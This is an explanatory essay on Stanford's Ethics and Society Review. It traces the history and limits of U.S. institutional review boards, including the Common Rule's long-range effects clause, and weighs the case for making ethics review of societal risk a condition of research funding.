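# Why Stanford created the Ethics and Society Review: research risks to society and the limits of institutional review boards

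## What institutional review boards do

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a Stanford University process that requires researchers applying for certain grants to say how their project might harm society, and what they will do about it, before they receive any money. The case for it rests on the claim that the federal rules for institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that approve research on people in the United States, cover harm to the people in a study but not harm to society at large (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*).

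### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

In 1932 the U.S. Public Health Service began studying 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, 399 of whom had syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. The researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood," a local name for several ailments, and gave them free medical exams, meals and burial insurance. They did not ask for informed consent. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it to the men. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, an Associated Press story exposed the study in 1972. An advisory panel then called it "ethically unjustified," and the government ended it that November.

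IRBs became compulsory in 1966, when the Public Health Service required every institution that took its grants to set one up, as the National Academies' *Regulatory History* recounts. They are often dated instead from the Tuskegee scandal. Bernstein and colleagues, for example, write that the IRB "arose from the Belmont Report in 1979," which was a reaction to Tuskegee. Other cases had prompted the 1966 policy, among them a 1963 study in which researchers injected live cancer cells into poor elderly patients at a New York hospital without their consent. The Service was still running the Tuskegee study when it issued the policy, and a committee had apparently reviewed that study too. Early committees were often lenient. A survey of 300 institutions with biomedical review committees, covering 1969, found that 34 percent had never modified or rejected a project.

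The Tuskegee study prompted Congress to act. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1973 and proposed a national board to regulate all federally funded research on people. The proposal didn't win enough support, so he introduced what became the *National Research Act* (1974). The Act endorsed new regulations from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Under these regulations, the department would not support research on people until a review committee had approved it. With the regulations already in place, the Act also created a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind such research.

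The commission published its principles in April 1979 as the Belmont Report, named for the conference center where it had met for four days in 1976. HHS hosts the full text on its page *Read the Belmont Report*. The report sets out three principles, each with a practical counterpart.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. In practice, it requires informed consent. The commission acknowledged that the principle is not always simple to apply. For example, respect seems to require that prisoners be free to volunteer for research, but the conditions of prison may pressure them into studies they would otherwise refuse.

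Beneficence here means an obligation to do no harm and to "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms." Applying this principle means systematically weighing risks against benefits.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. In practice, it requires researchers to select subjects fairly. The commission cited the Tuskegee study as an example of injustice because the researchers had used poor rural Black men to study a disease that was not confined to them.

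A first draft of the regulations, in August 1979, would have extended IRB review to all research on people at any institution that received the department's money, whoever paid for the particular study. Social scientists read the draft as covering interviews with public officials and observation at public events, and some argued that it violated the First Amendment. The final regulations of January 1981 covered only research that HHS funded, and they allowed exemptions for much survey, interview and observational work. The head of the office that wrote them later cited an estimate that up to 80 percent of the social and behavioral research the department funded was exempt under the new rules. The National Academies history makes it fairly clear that researchers' objections did much to narrow the scope of IRB review.

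In June 1991, fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted the core of HHS's 1981 regulations in identical words, which became known as the Common Rule. Officials began work on an overhaul in 2011 and published it in January 2017. After two amendments, the general compliance date was January 21, 2019 (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). The revision widened the exemptions for low-risk studies and reduced repeat reviews. HHS may revise the rule again. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, quoted a federal notice that HHS was drafting further changes to reduce the burden on researchers and boards, but as of September 2026 the department had not published a proposal.

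### Who sits on a board, and what comes before it

As of June 2026, the federal regulations in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* require an IRB to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one member must work mainly in science, at least one must work mainly outside it, and at least one must have no employment or family tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in its review. The board can call in outside experts, who do not vote.

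Whether a project has to go to the board depends mostly on two definitions. The first defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation," that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." Journalism, biography and oral history fall outside this definition when they focus on the specific people they describe. Several government activities, such as public health surveillance and criminal investigation, are also excluded.

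A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" does one of two things in the course of research, whether that investigator is a professional or a student:

- "obtains information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction with the individual," and then "uses, studies, or analyzes" them; or
- "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens."

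Biospecimens are samples such as blood or tissue. Under the second part of the definition, a researcher can have human subjects without meeting them, for instance by reading medical records that include patients' names. The *Human Subject* entry in Stanford's research glossary repeats the federal definition word for word.

The Common Rule applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. HHS lists about twenty such agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense. Universities can hold other research to the same standard or a looser one. For example, University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations* allow its board to adapt the federal criteria for low-risk studies with no federal involvement.

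*Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* (Walch-Patterson, 2020) sorts covered research into three tiers of scrutiny. Exempt studies, such as most anonymous surveys, are free from nearly all the requirements, though some need a limited privacy check. Expedited review, which the chair or one experienced member can carry out, is for research with no more than "minimal risk," meaning risk no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in a routine medical or psychological examination. The full board reviews everything else at a meeting, where approval requires a majority of the members present.

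The board can approve a study, require changes as a condition of approval, or refuse it. A reviewer working alone under the expedited procedure can approve a study or require changes but cannot refuse it. When the board refuses a study, it must give its reasons in writing, and the investigator has a right to respond. The regulations also leave room for further review, since university officials may turn down a study that the IRB has approved, though they may not approve one that it has not.

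These powers have force because agencies may not spend federal funds on covered research that fails to meet the rules. Regulators have sometimes acted against much more than a single project. According to the National Academies history, the federal oversight office suspended nearly all research at Johns Hopkins University in July 2001 after a healthy young woman died in a study about asthma medications. Such severe sanctions are rare. From 1990 to 1995 the office's predecessor made only 15 site visits in the course of more than 200 investigations. In 1998 the HHS inspector general reported that the boards themselves "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise."

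### The criteria for approval

Section 46.111 of the Common Rule contains the tests a study must pass. The board has to find that every one of them holds. In the current wording given by eCFR, the main ones are these:

1. "Risks to subjects are minimized," through sound research design and procedures that "do not unnecessarily expose subjects to risk."
2. Those risks are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects," and to "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result," with possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge left out of the risks.
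3. "Selection of subjects is equitable."
4. "Informed consent will be sought from each prospective subject" or from someone with legal authority to act for that person.
5. Consent will be "appropriately documented or appropriately waived."
6. Where appropriate, the team has an adequate plan to keep subjects safe by monitoring the data it collects.
7. Where appropriate, the team has adequate safeguards for subjects' privacy and for the confidentiality of their data.

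A study must also include additional safeguards for any subjects likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, who may include children, prisoners and people with impaired decision-making capacity.

### One study before a board

Suppose a university engineering lab has built a motorized glove for people whose grip is weak after a stroke. The team has a National Science Foundation grant and wants twenty volunteers to come in for two hours each and use the glove to pick up cups, keys and coins. Sensors will record the force on each finger, and a camera will film the hand and face.

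The glove study is research because the team plans a systematic comparison of grip with and without the glove and means to publish the result. If a therapist fitted the glove to one patient simply to help her hold a fork, the Belmont Report would class that as practice, and no IRB would need to review it. The volunteers are human subjects because they are living people and the team gets its information by interacting with them. If the engineers had tested the glove only on a mechanical hand, there would be no human subjects and nothing for the board to review.

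The next step is to decide which level of review the study needs. The rule has an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions," which must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, such as playing an online game or solving puzzles under noise. A motor that pulls on weakened fingers does not fit this description well. The exemption also covers only information from subjects' spoken or written answers or from audiovisual recording, which leaves out the force sensor data. Expedited review is possible if the risk is minimal and the study falls in a category HHS has listed. In this example, the chair has doubts about the motor and sends the study to the full board. If the lab hopes to sell the glove as a medical device, it may also have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, which, as HHS notes, has separate regulations for clinical investigations of such products.

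The board starts with the risks. The glove could pinch skin, strain a joint or exhaust someone. Members might ask for a cap on the motor's force, a release button within reach of the other hand, and rest breaks. The rule favors using procedures that subjects undergo anyway, so members might also ask why the team wants to measure everybody's grip strength if the volunteers' clinic already does so as part of their care.

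Then the board asks whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The volunteers return the glove after two hours and gain almost nothing from it, so the knowledge the study produces has to justify the risk. The quality of the design is therefore an ethical matter. If twenty people are too few to show whether the glove works, even a small risk of a strained finger is unjustified. The board counts only the risks that the study adds, not those of the volunteers' ordinary physiotherapy.

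The board would ask who the twenty volunteers are. Stroke survivors are a defensible choice because people like them stand to benefit. Filling the study with residents of the nursing home across the road because they are nearby and unlikely to object would be much harder to defend. The Belmont commission had something close to this in mind when it warned against choosing people for "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability." Because some strokes impair judgment or speech, the board would also want to know how the team will tell whether a volunteer has understood, and who may consent for one who cannot.

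The consent form must open with the key information a person needs to decide whether to take part. It must explain the study's purpose, the length of the session, the procedures and the foreseeable risks, and make clear that the volunteer can stop at any time without penalty. If the board judges the risk to be more than minimal, the form must also explain whether treatment or compensation is available for an injury. It may not ask volunteers to give up the right to sue for negligence. The amount of payment is a matter of judgment. Covering a volunteer's time and travel is fine, but a sum large enough to make a poor volunteer ignore discomfort such as a sore wrist may be undue influence. Volunteers normally sign the form and take a copy home, and a researcher can read it aloud to those who have trouble reading.

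Boards have long put much of their effort into consent forms, with mixed results. A University of Michigan team studied IRBs at 61 institutions for the national commission in the 1970s and found that nearly all the changes boards made to consent procedures were changes to the forms, and that the altered forms were no more complete or easier to read than the others. The study predates the requirement to present key information first, but it is still a reason not to take a polished form as proof that a volunteer understood.

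The board will also ask whether someone will monitor the force readings and reports of soreness during the sessions, so that the team notices if the third and fourth volunteers both have swollen knuckles. Because the videos show faces, the board will ask who can view them, whether the team stores names separately from them, and when the team will delete the videos.

The board will most likely approve the study with a few changes. The team must then get the board's approval before changing anything else, unless a subject is in immediate danger, and must promptly report unanticipated problems. The board can send someone to observe a session, and it can suspend or end its approval if the glove causes unexpected serious harm. If the study went to the full board, the board reviews it again at least once a year, normally until only the data analysis is left.

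## Which risks to society fall outside IRB review

The board that reviewed the motorized glove asked about pinched skin, tired volunteers and who could watch the videos. It had no reason to ask what would happen if the glove went on sale, an insurer wanted the grip data, or a warehouse gave the glove to healthy workers to speed them up. The ESR's founders argue that IRBs leave such risks unreviewed. They are largely right, because of two separate rules. Some projects never reach a board because they involve no one who meets the definition of a human subject. When a board does review a study, it should not consider certain risks under the long-range effects clause, a sentence in section 46.111 of the Common Rule.

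Bernstein and colleagues write that the federal "definition of human subjects research" excludes review of harm to society, and they quote the long-range effects clause as proof. But the clause is part of the approval criteria, which apply only to studies with human subjects. Projects without human subjects would therefore still go unreviewed if HHS deleted the clause. If HHS widened the definition instead, boards would review more projects but still have to ignore the risks that the clause excludes.

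### Research with no human subject

Under the federal definition, research involves human subjects only if the researcher obtains information *about* a living individual. Bernstein and colleagues report that Stanford's IRBs treat research as having no human subjects when its topic is an algorithm rather than human behavior.

Plenty of AI research uses records of people, but most of it doesn't get full review. Elisa Hurley, then head of PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, explained why in *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022). Companies hold much of the data, often outside the reach of the federal rules. Other research uses public posts or records stripped of names, and is largely exempt. The people in the training data also usually face little risk, because the serious harm falls on the people the system is later used on.

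Her example is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Its designers used past health care spending to measure need. Black patients had spent less because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A board protecting the privacy of the people in the training records could have found nothing wrong.

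Even AI studies that reach a board tend to get a light review. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises HHS on these rules, addressed AI research in *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It expected boards to class most such studies as minimal risk, use the expedited procedure and waive consent. It concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people involved.

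### What the clause excludes

When a board weighs a study's risks against its benefits, it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy, among the risks it is responsible for reviewing.

The phrase "applying knowledge gained" largely determines which risks fall outside IRB review. It covers harm that occurs when somebody learns what a study found, acts on it, and leaves another person worse off. It doesn't cover harm from the study's own procedures. If a volunteer in a vaccine trial infects his wife, nobody has applied any knowledge. The wording fits AI awkwardly, since a lab that releases a trained model hands over a working tool that a stranger can misuse without understanding anything the lab learned.

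The rule does not define "long-range," which could mean distant in time or distant in cause. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP chose the second meaning. The committee imagined a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with juvenile records. It thought a board should consider whether the study could stigmatize the families, because that harm would come directly from the research. The results might also persuade officials to put such families under surveillance or force the boys into boot camps. That harm depends on a chain of later decisions, so the committee placed it outside the board's concern. On this reading, a board may consider some harms to communities even when they come from published results.

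The clause mentions public policy only as an example, so it can also cover commercial uses and deliberate misuse. The example shows the sort of case the drafters had in mind, in which a study leads to harm only through another person's decision.

The exclusion applies only to risks. The board must still count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favor, and that importance may include benefits to society as a whole. SACHRP called this treatment "asymmetric" and observed that AI research gains from it because the most important harms of such research fall on groups. A commenter on Hurley's second PRIMR post suggested that a board could treat the "importance" of the knowledge as negative if the foreseeable result of a study is that people lose benefits or go to prison. This reading is ingenious, but it brings harms that the clause excludes from the risk assessment back into the benefit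 assessment, and a cautious board would be unlikely to rely on it.

### Where the clause came from

The National Commission, which wrote the Belmont Report, also wrote the first version of the clause. It appears in *Institutional Review Boards: Report and Recommendations* (1978), in a comment on the recommendation that risks to subjects be reasonable. The commission's example, slightly longer than today's, was effects on public policy "affecting a segment of the population." The commission said such consequences "may be relevant to a policy decision by an institution" about whether to allow the research, and that the IRB could advise the institution's leaders. The current clause keeps the exclusion but omits the IRB's advisory role.

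HEW (1979), the department that became HHS, published its proposed rules on August 14, 1979. HHS (1981) later reported that the proposal kept the commission's approval criteria. The department received more than 500 comments on the commission's report and the proposal combined. A few called the clause unclear and asked the department to remove it, while a few others supported it.

In the final rule of January 1981, HHS responded by restating the limit. It advised boards to consider only what may result from the conduct of the research, not possible long-range effects on public policy. Neither this reply nor the commission's comment gives a reason. HHS did explain that it dropped a proposed requirement for boards to judge a study's scientific methods because peer review already did that, but it named no other body that would consider long-range effects.

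One plausible motive is fear of political interference. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag 2009) recounts that social scientists had objected to local review from the start. In 1966 the American Sociological Association warned that a local committee "may be incompetent or biased" and could threaten the freedom of research. A board that could judge the possible consequences of a study of welfare or schooling would have been close to what the sociologists feared. But this is a guess, and HHS did not mention the point in its reply.

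The Belmont Report takes a broader view of risk. In a passage that SACHRP quotes, the commission wrote that the risks and benefits of research may affect subjects, their families and "society at large," and that those affecting the subject "will normally carry special weight." This implies that effects on everyone else carry at least some weight, but the clause gives none to later harms. The two texts' different purposes may explain the mismatch. The Belmont Report set out principles and, as HEW's notice publishing the *Belmont Report* (1979) pointed out, made no specific recommendations for administrative action, whereas the commission's report on IRBs made many.

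### Three studies

In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, the bioethicist among the ESR's founders, described a team developing wearable robots. He said the researchers "did a great job" on the risks to their volunteers but had ignored the literature on designing with later uses in mind. For example, he said, wearing the devices in ordinary life would probably raise privacy problems that do not arise in a laboratory.

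A board reviews this study because the people wearing the robots are human subjects, but the clause probably keeps it from considering privacy problems among future customers. Those problems are easy to foresee, but they are remote in SACHRP's sense because they depend on somebody developing and selling the product. Testing the robots on a public street would change the answer, because the sensors might record passersby during the study itself, and SACHRP lists that kind of recording among the risks a board should notice.

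In the second study, a better-known Stanford project, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported in 2017 that an algorithm trained on photographs from a dating site could predict, much better than chance, whether a person was gay or straight. PRIMR recounts that critics feared governments that persecute gay people would use such a tool. Stanford's IRB approved the study, although one might expect research on photographs already online never to reach a board. The limit that matters here is therefore the clause, because a police force that copied the method would be applying knowledge gained in the research. Wang and Kosinski presented their paper as a warning about a threat to gay people's privacy. Under the clause, a board could count the value of that warning as a benefit but would have to leave out the danger that somebody would use the paper to build such a tool.

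In 2014, political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth sent about 100,000 Montana voters a flyer with the state seal and a title that made it look like an official voter guide. It placed candidates for the state supreme court, a nonpartisan office, on a scale from liberal to conservative, with Barack Obama and Mitt Romney as reference points. The researchers wanted to learn whether such information would affect voting in judicial races. After complaints from Montana, the presidents of both universities apologized. Dartmouth's IRB had approved the study, but the researchers had not submitted it to Stanford's.

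The fear was that the flyer would sway the election. That harm is difficult for an IRB to consider because the approval criteria refer to risks to *subjects*, and neither a candidate who loses votes nor a Montanan who never saw the flyer but has to live with the result is a subject. The clause does not cover the harm, because the researchers had not yet gained any knowledge for anyone to apply when the flyers arrived. The definition of a human subject is not clearly an obstacle either, since the team intervened with voters to see what they would do.

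The rule barely addresses harm to people who are not research subjects. Boards must have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others," but the general approval criteria do not mention risks to others. SACHRP found nothing in the regulations that forbids boards to consider these risks, and urged them to do so when the risk is direct and more than minimal. The federal Office for Human Research Protections had already held a workshop on the question, *Review of Third-Party Research Risk: Is There a Role for IRBs?* (2021).

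The ESR's division of labor with the IRB does not settle which of them should review the Montana case. A table in Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions for applicants, assigns risks to human subjects and risks "arising during the research" to the IRB. It assigns risks to society and risks that arise after the research is complete to the ESR. The mailer threatened society during the research, so it fits one criterion for each. Still, the founders clearly want the ESR to consider such cases, since Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* web page lists the chance that elections research "might influence electoral outcomes" among the risks researchers must face.

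### Are IRBs "prohibited"?

The founders have described the limit in stronger and weaker terms. The instructions to applicants state that IRBs are "prohibited from considering ethical and societal risks" to society. The ESR web page states that the Common Rule "specifically disallows" such review, but then that the rule is "generally interpreted" to mean boards should decline it. The page quotes the clause without its public-policy example, which makes the clause look a little broader than it is.

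It is fair to say that boards are prohibited from considering later misuse in the face-image study. The clause says "should not" rather than the stricter "shall not," but SACHRP also calls it a prohibition, and a board that rejected a study over later misuse would violate it. "Prohibited" is too strong for risks to society in general, because it does not fit the Montana mailer or, on SACHRP's reading, stigma that comes directly from publication.

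The milder statement is better supported. In July 2022 SACHRP judged that "most IRBs" would take the clause to rule out protection against group harms from profiling or entrenched bias. Four months earlier the same committee had reported that many boards regularly consider risks to people outside a study. The two findings are compatible, since a board can consider risks to a volunteer's family and still ignore what an algorithm does after release. Both rest on the committee's judgment rather than a count of boards. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady add, in a clinical trials textbook chapter titled *Institutional Review Board Approval*, that IRBs may differ in how they read the exclusion.

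### Should boards have a wider remit?

The best argument for the limit is that an IRB can stop a study. Almost any finding could eventually hurt somebody. The founders concede this on the ESR web page, where they call worry about IRB overreach "not unreasonable." In a comment under PRIMR's second post, the reader who proposed counting knowledge as negative also recalled a meeting where it became clear that some IRB staff would regard research supporting the value of gun control as harmful. Staff elsewhere might feel the same about research that supports gun ownership. A board with open-ended power to judge social consequences could block either project, and the researcher would have no clear standard to appeal to. Boards are also busy, and SACHRP acknowledged complaints of "mission creep," the habit of handing IRBs every ethical question a university has.

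Hurley disagreed. She accepted that universities have long tolerated the risk of misuse to protect academic freedom, but argued that AI makes this policy harder to defend. A system trained on past decisions tends to repeat their injustices, and its users often cannot see how it reaches a result. She also argued that researchers who spend public money have a duty to the public to consider the consequences of their work. Evans (2024), in *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research*, adds that individual consent cannot solve the problem, because when some members of a small tribal community share their data, researchers can draw conclusions about relatives and neighbors who refused.

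Some critics question the regulations themselves. In *Big health data research and group harm* (2022), Megan Doerr and Sara Meeder questioned whether the current rules block a full ethical review of health-data research that may harm groups. In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016), Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford focused on the definition of a human subject. They objected that the revision of the Common Rule then under way would leave most data science outside human-subjects review, especially work on public datasets, and called for a fuller account of how research affects the people behind the data. Each proposal would address only one of the two limits. As of 2021, Bernstein and colleagues found that wider definitions of a human subject had not been widely adopted in practice.

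The ESR's founders cite Microsoft as the main exception. Its research division set up the Microsoft Research Ethics Review Program in 2013, and reviewers there consider effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. The founders describe the program as an IRB that includes such risks in its definition of "human subjects," and they drew on it when designing the ESR. The program shows that an ethics board can work with a broader remit, but it is weaker evidence about what a university IRB may do, because the Common Rule does not bind a company that funds its own research unless the company agrees to follow it.

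In its advice on AI, SACHRP asked HHS to reconsider what counts as identifiable and as public information, since researchers can now infer private facts from data that contains no names. The committee also wanted formal guidance so that HHS would weigh predictable benefits and harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. It warned that leaving the matter to each institution would produce a "patchwork" in which some groups had much better protection than others.

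### Federal policy since 2022

HHS has not widened the scope of IRB review, and the clause was still in the federal code in June 2026. The advisory committee issued a second document on AI, *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, in October 2022. As of May 2026, no later title on HHS's list of the committee's recommendations mentions AI or risks to society. The newest entry, from October 2024, is about uninformative research. The list carries a notice that the committee's advice does not represent the department's official views.

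The federal government does, however, consider risks to society in one field. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research," which broadly means experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. The order covers research that seeks any of seven listed outcomes and "could cause significant societal consequences." In *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) say the second condition was new to institutional oversight. They argue that reviewers should assume containment may fail and ask whether the consequences would be acceptable given the expected benefits. They also call for scientists to develop uniform assessment criteria.

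The order assigns this work to funders and to biosafety committees, which oversee laboratory hazards, not to IRBs. An escaped virus resembles the Montana mailer more than the face-image study, because the research itself would do the damage. But the seven outcomes come from earlier federal policies on "dual use" research, the first issued in 2012. Those policies cover knowledge and products that someone could use to cause harm, which is much the same kind of risk that the Common Rule excludes from IRB review.

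## The argument for making ethics review a condition of funding

Federal officials needed almost six years for their last overhaul of the Common Rule. A grant program can add a condition to its next call for proposals. The ESR's founders took the quicker route. They gave their reasons in the 2021 preprint by Bernstein and colleagues and in the version that the journal PNAS published that December, *Ethics and society review*. Their argument has five premises:

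1. Research can harm a society without harming anyone who takes part in it.
2. Existing review does not deal with that harm.
3. Voluntary tools, such as ethics checklists and drop-in advice, reach only the researchers who want them.
4. Requirements at publication come after researchers have made their main design choices.
5. Researchers need money, so a funder can make every applicant think about harm, and can do so early.

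Debra Satz, the philosopher among the founders, explained in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* how research can cause harm without harming its participants. Some harms, she said, fall on institutions and on "the general social fabric." A letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF) that the founders signed (Stanford HAI, 2024) included a more concrete example, in which a team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Such a project can be done without volunteers, but someone could use the algorithm to look for poisons.

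The founders are mostly right that American boards don't consider research's risks to society, because of the definition of a human subject and the long-range effects clause. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024), a survey of 22 countries published in *Science*, found that only the United States prohibited ethics committees from considering a study's implications for society. Eight countries required committees to consider them and 13 permitted it. But permission doesn't guarantee that committees will consider them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British report on ethics committees and AI, found that committees traditionally review only research with human subjects, and consider only how researchers will conduct it.

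When ethics advice is voluntary, an engineer who sees nothing wrong with a project has no reason to seek it. Stanford HAI calls this "self-selection bias" and gives it as a reason for withholding grant money until applicants finish the review.

### Ethics review at publication

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and that the organizers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. Prunkl and colleagues pointed out that the project is over by the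 time a paper reaches a conference.

So the founders are right about the timing. It is harder to establish whether the timing matters, and the best evidence came five years later. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) examines what authors do after a reviewer flags their paper and the conference rejects it. The study uses the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all submissions and their reviews, including those of rejected papers.

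They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions of those papers, read the likely matches by hand and confirmed 446. Then they compared the two versions of each paper to see whether the authors had changed the methods or procedures the reviewer objected to.

In 217 cases the authors made no observable change related to the concern. In another 153 they mainly changed how they described it, for instance by adding a paragraph on limitations. These two groups make up 83 percent of the cases. In the other 76 they made more substantial changes, such as removing identifying details, adding safety tests or restricting access to the data.

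This evidence is decent support for the founders' argument, but it has some large gaps. The sample leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected by ICLR nor withdrawn, even though their authors may have made changes to get in. It also misses anyone who dropped a project because of a flag, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. And the study has no comparison group of projects that were reviewed early.

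There is also a rival explanation for the 83 percent. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the paper's next version. If this explanation is right, reviewers' loss of leverage is as much of a problem as the lateness of review. That should worry the ESR's founders a little, since a funder also loses much of its hold over a project once it has paid out the grant. One researcher interviewed called peer review closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research, but only three of the 25 invited took part, too few to settle the matter.

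Late review can still catch problems. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reports that peer reviewers have objected to security studies that IRBs had let through, possibly because the boards did not understand the data or the methods. A conference can also prevent the release of a harmful dataset that an early reviewer may never have seen. Nishi and colleagues want both early and late review. They would require authors to make an early ethics submission before sending in a full paper, and to confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

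### The funder's leverage

In an interview with the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, Michael Bernstein, the computer scientist among the founders, argued for tying ethics review to funding because many AI projects need money but don't need IRB review. Funders had used this leverage before. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the European Union's Horizon 2020 program put every proposal in line for a grant through an ethics procedure. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and at least two outside experts examined the proposals that went on to a full screening. The NSF has long asked applicants about the "broader impacts" of their work, but funders word such questions almost entirely in terms of benefits, as Prunkl and colleagues observe, so applicants have little reason to mention possible harms.

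One British research council required nanoscientists to submit a register of risks, including environmental and societal ones, with their grant applications. According to Prunkl and colleagues, very few applicants mentioned environmental effects and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had too little guidance and felt "out of their depth." The few who considered broader risks had brought in specialists from other fields.

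This result is a problem for the argument as it stands, because the council had leverage and asked everyone early, yet still got almost nothing about society. But it does support two other parts of the ESR's design. Stanford HAI says the form now includes questions such as whose interests the project leaves out and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions. A panel from several disciplines then points out risks the applicants missed. The toxicity project's team found the danger of misuse by using the examples on the form, and the panel pressed for stronger safeguards than the team had first offered.

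If the five premises are true, a willing funder can get a written answer about harm to society from every applicant while there is still time to change the project. That is useful, but the founders claim more when they say in *Ethics and society review* that the ESR "fills this moral gap." The premises don't show that the answers will be good, that the researchers will keep their promises, or that the reviewers must form a separate body.

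### A body outside the IRB

The federal limits on IRBs are the legal reason for a separate body. The new body needed only a funder willing to hold back money until the researchers had dealt with the risks, an arrangement that the political scientist Margaret Levi, another founder, described to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences.

Working outside the regulations also let the founders choose a different kind of review, which Levi called "more of a collaborative than a compliance model." IRBs apply an agreed list of criteria, but no such list exists for harm to society, so the ESR's panel discusses the risks with the researchers and asks for better ways to reduce them.

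| | IRB | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Risks to the people in a study | Risks to society, groups within it and the world |
| Timing | Before work with human subjects begins, with later checks on some studies | Before the funder releases the money |
| Contents | Study plan, consent form, privacy safeguards | ESR statement naming risks and ways to reduce them |
| Outcomes | Approval, required changes or refusal | Release of the money, more discussion, or a warning to the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks |

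Others wanted a committee for AI research before the ESR's founders did. The law professor Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014, and Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach called for a coordinating committee on new technologies in 2015. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, Jordan (2019) complained that people who made such proposals rarely explained how a committee would work. Jordan modeled the proposed AI committee on institutional biosafety committees and borrowed some features from the boards for human and animal research. The committee would review riskier projects in more depth. The ESR's founders drew more on the grant process than on existing committees.

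Others would rather broaden what existing university committees review. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that ethics committees ask researchers for statements on societal impact, though it suggested funders could require them too. Gold (2026), in *Pushing the Limits*, wants university ethics policies to cover the environmental impact of heavy computing. Broadening existing review seems simpler in a country like Britain. In the United States it would work only for research outside the federal rules, unless HHS changed those rules.

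### Objections and replies

Some early outside criticism came in September 2021, when the Data Ethics Club, a discussion group that included researchers from the University of Bristol and people from industry, talked about the founders' preprint. Most of the group liked the idea, but they pointed out that the people a project might affect had no part in the decisions, and that a small number of reviewers would struggle to think of everyone with a stake. They also doubted that there was enough agreement about society's goals to judge science against them.

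Satz argues that no single profession should decide. She told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that ethicists could not settle these problems by pronouncing "from on high," and the first panel drew faculty from fields as far apart as anthropology and management science. This reasonably answers the fear of rule by philosophers, but it gives no say to people outside the faculty, such as hospital patients or warehouse workers. By 2024, according to Stanford HAI, the panel was raising the exclusion of affected communities as a risk in 26 percent of the projects it reviewed, so it has been asking researchers to include communities that its founders did not include on the panel.

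A second complaint is that nobody can foresee what research will lead to. Prunkl and colleagues think this is especially hard for basic work on machine learning, where one technique may have many uses. Someone in the Data Ethics Club asked whether the mathematician David Hilbert was to blame for the atomic bomb because physicists used his work. The founders can answer that a review doesn't need to predict everything to be useful. For example, the panel raised with one team the risk that an insurer could misuse a cancer-diagnosis tool, which doesn't take much foresight to predict.

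Review before funding works for harms that are visible at the start. To catch harms that emerge later, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended reviewing high-risk projects more than once, for example when researchers collect data and again when they publish. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, had already argued for reviewing studies afterward as well as beforehand. Levi partly conceded this in 2021, when she said the team was considering how to help researchers who discovered new risks partway through.

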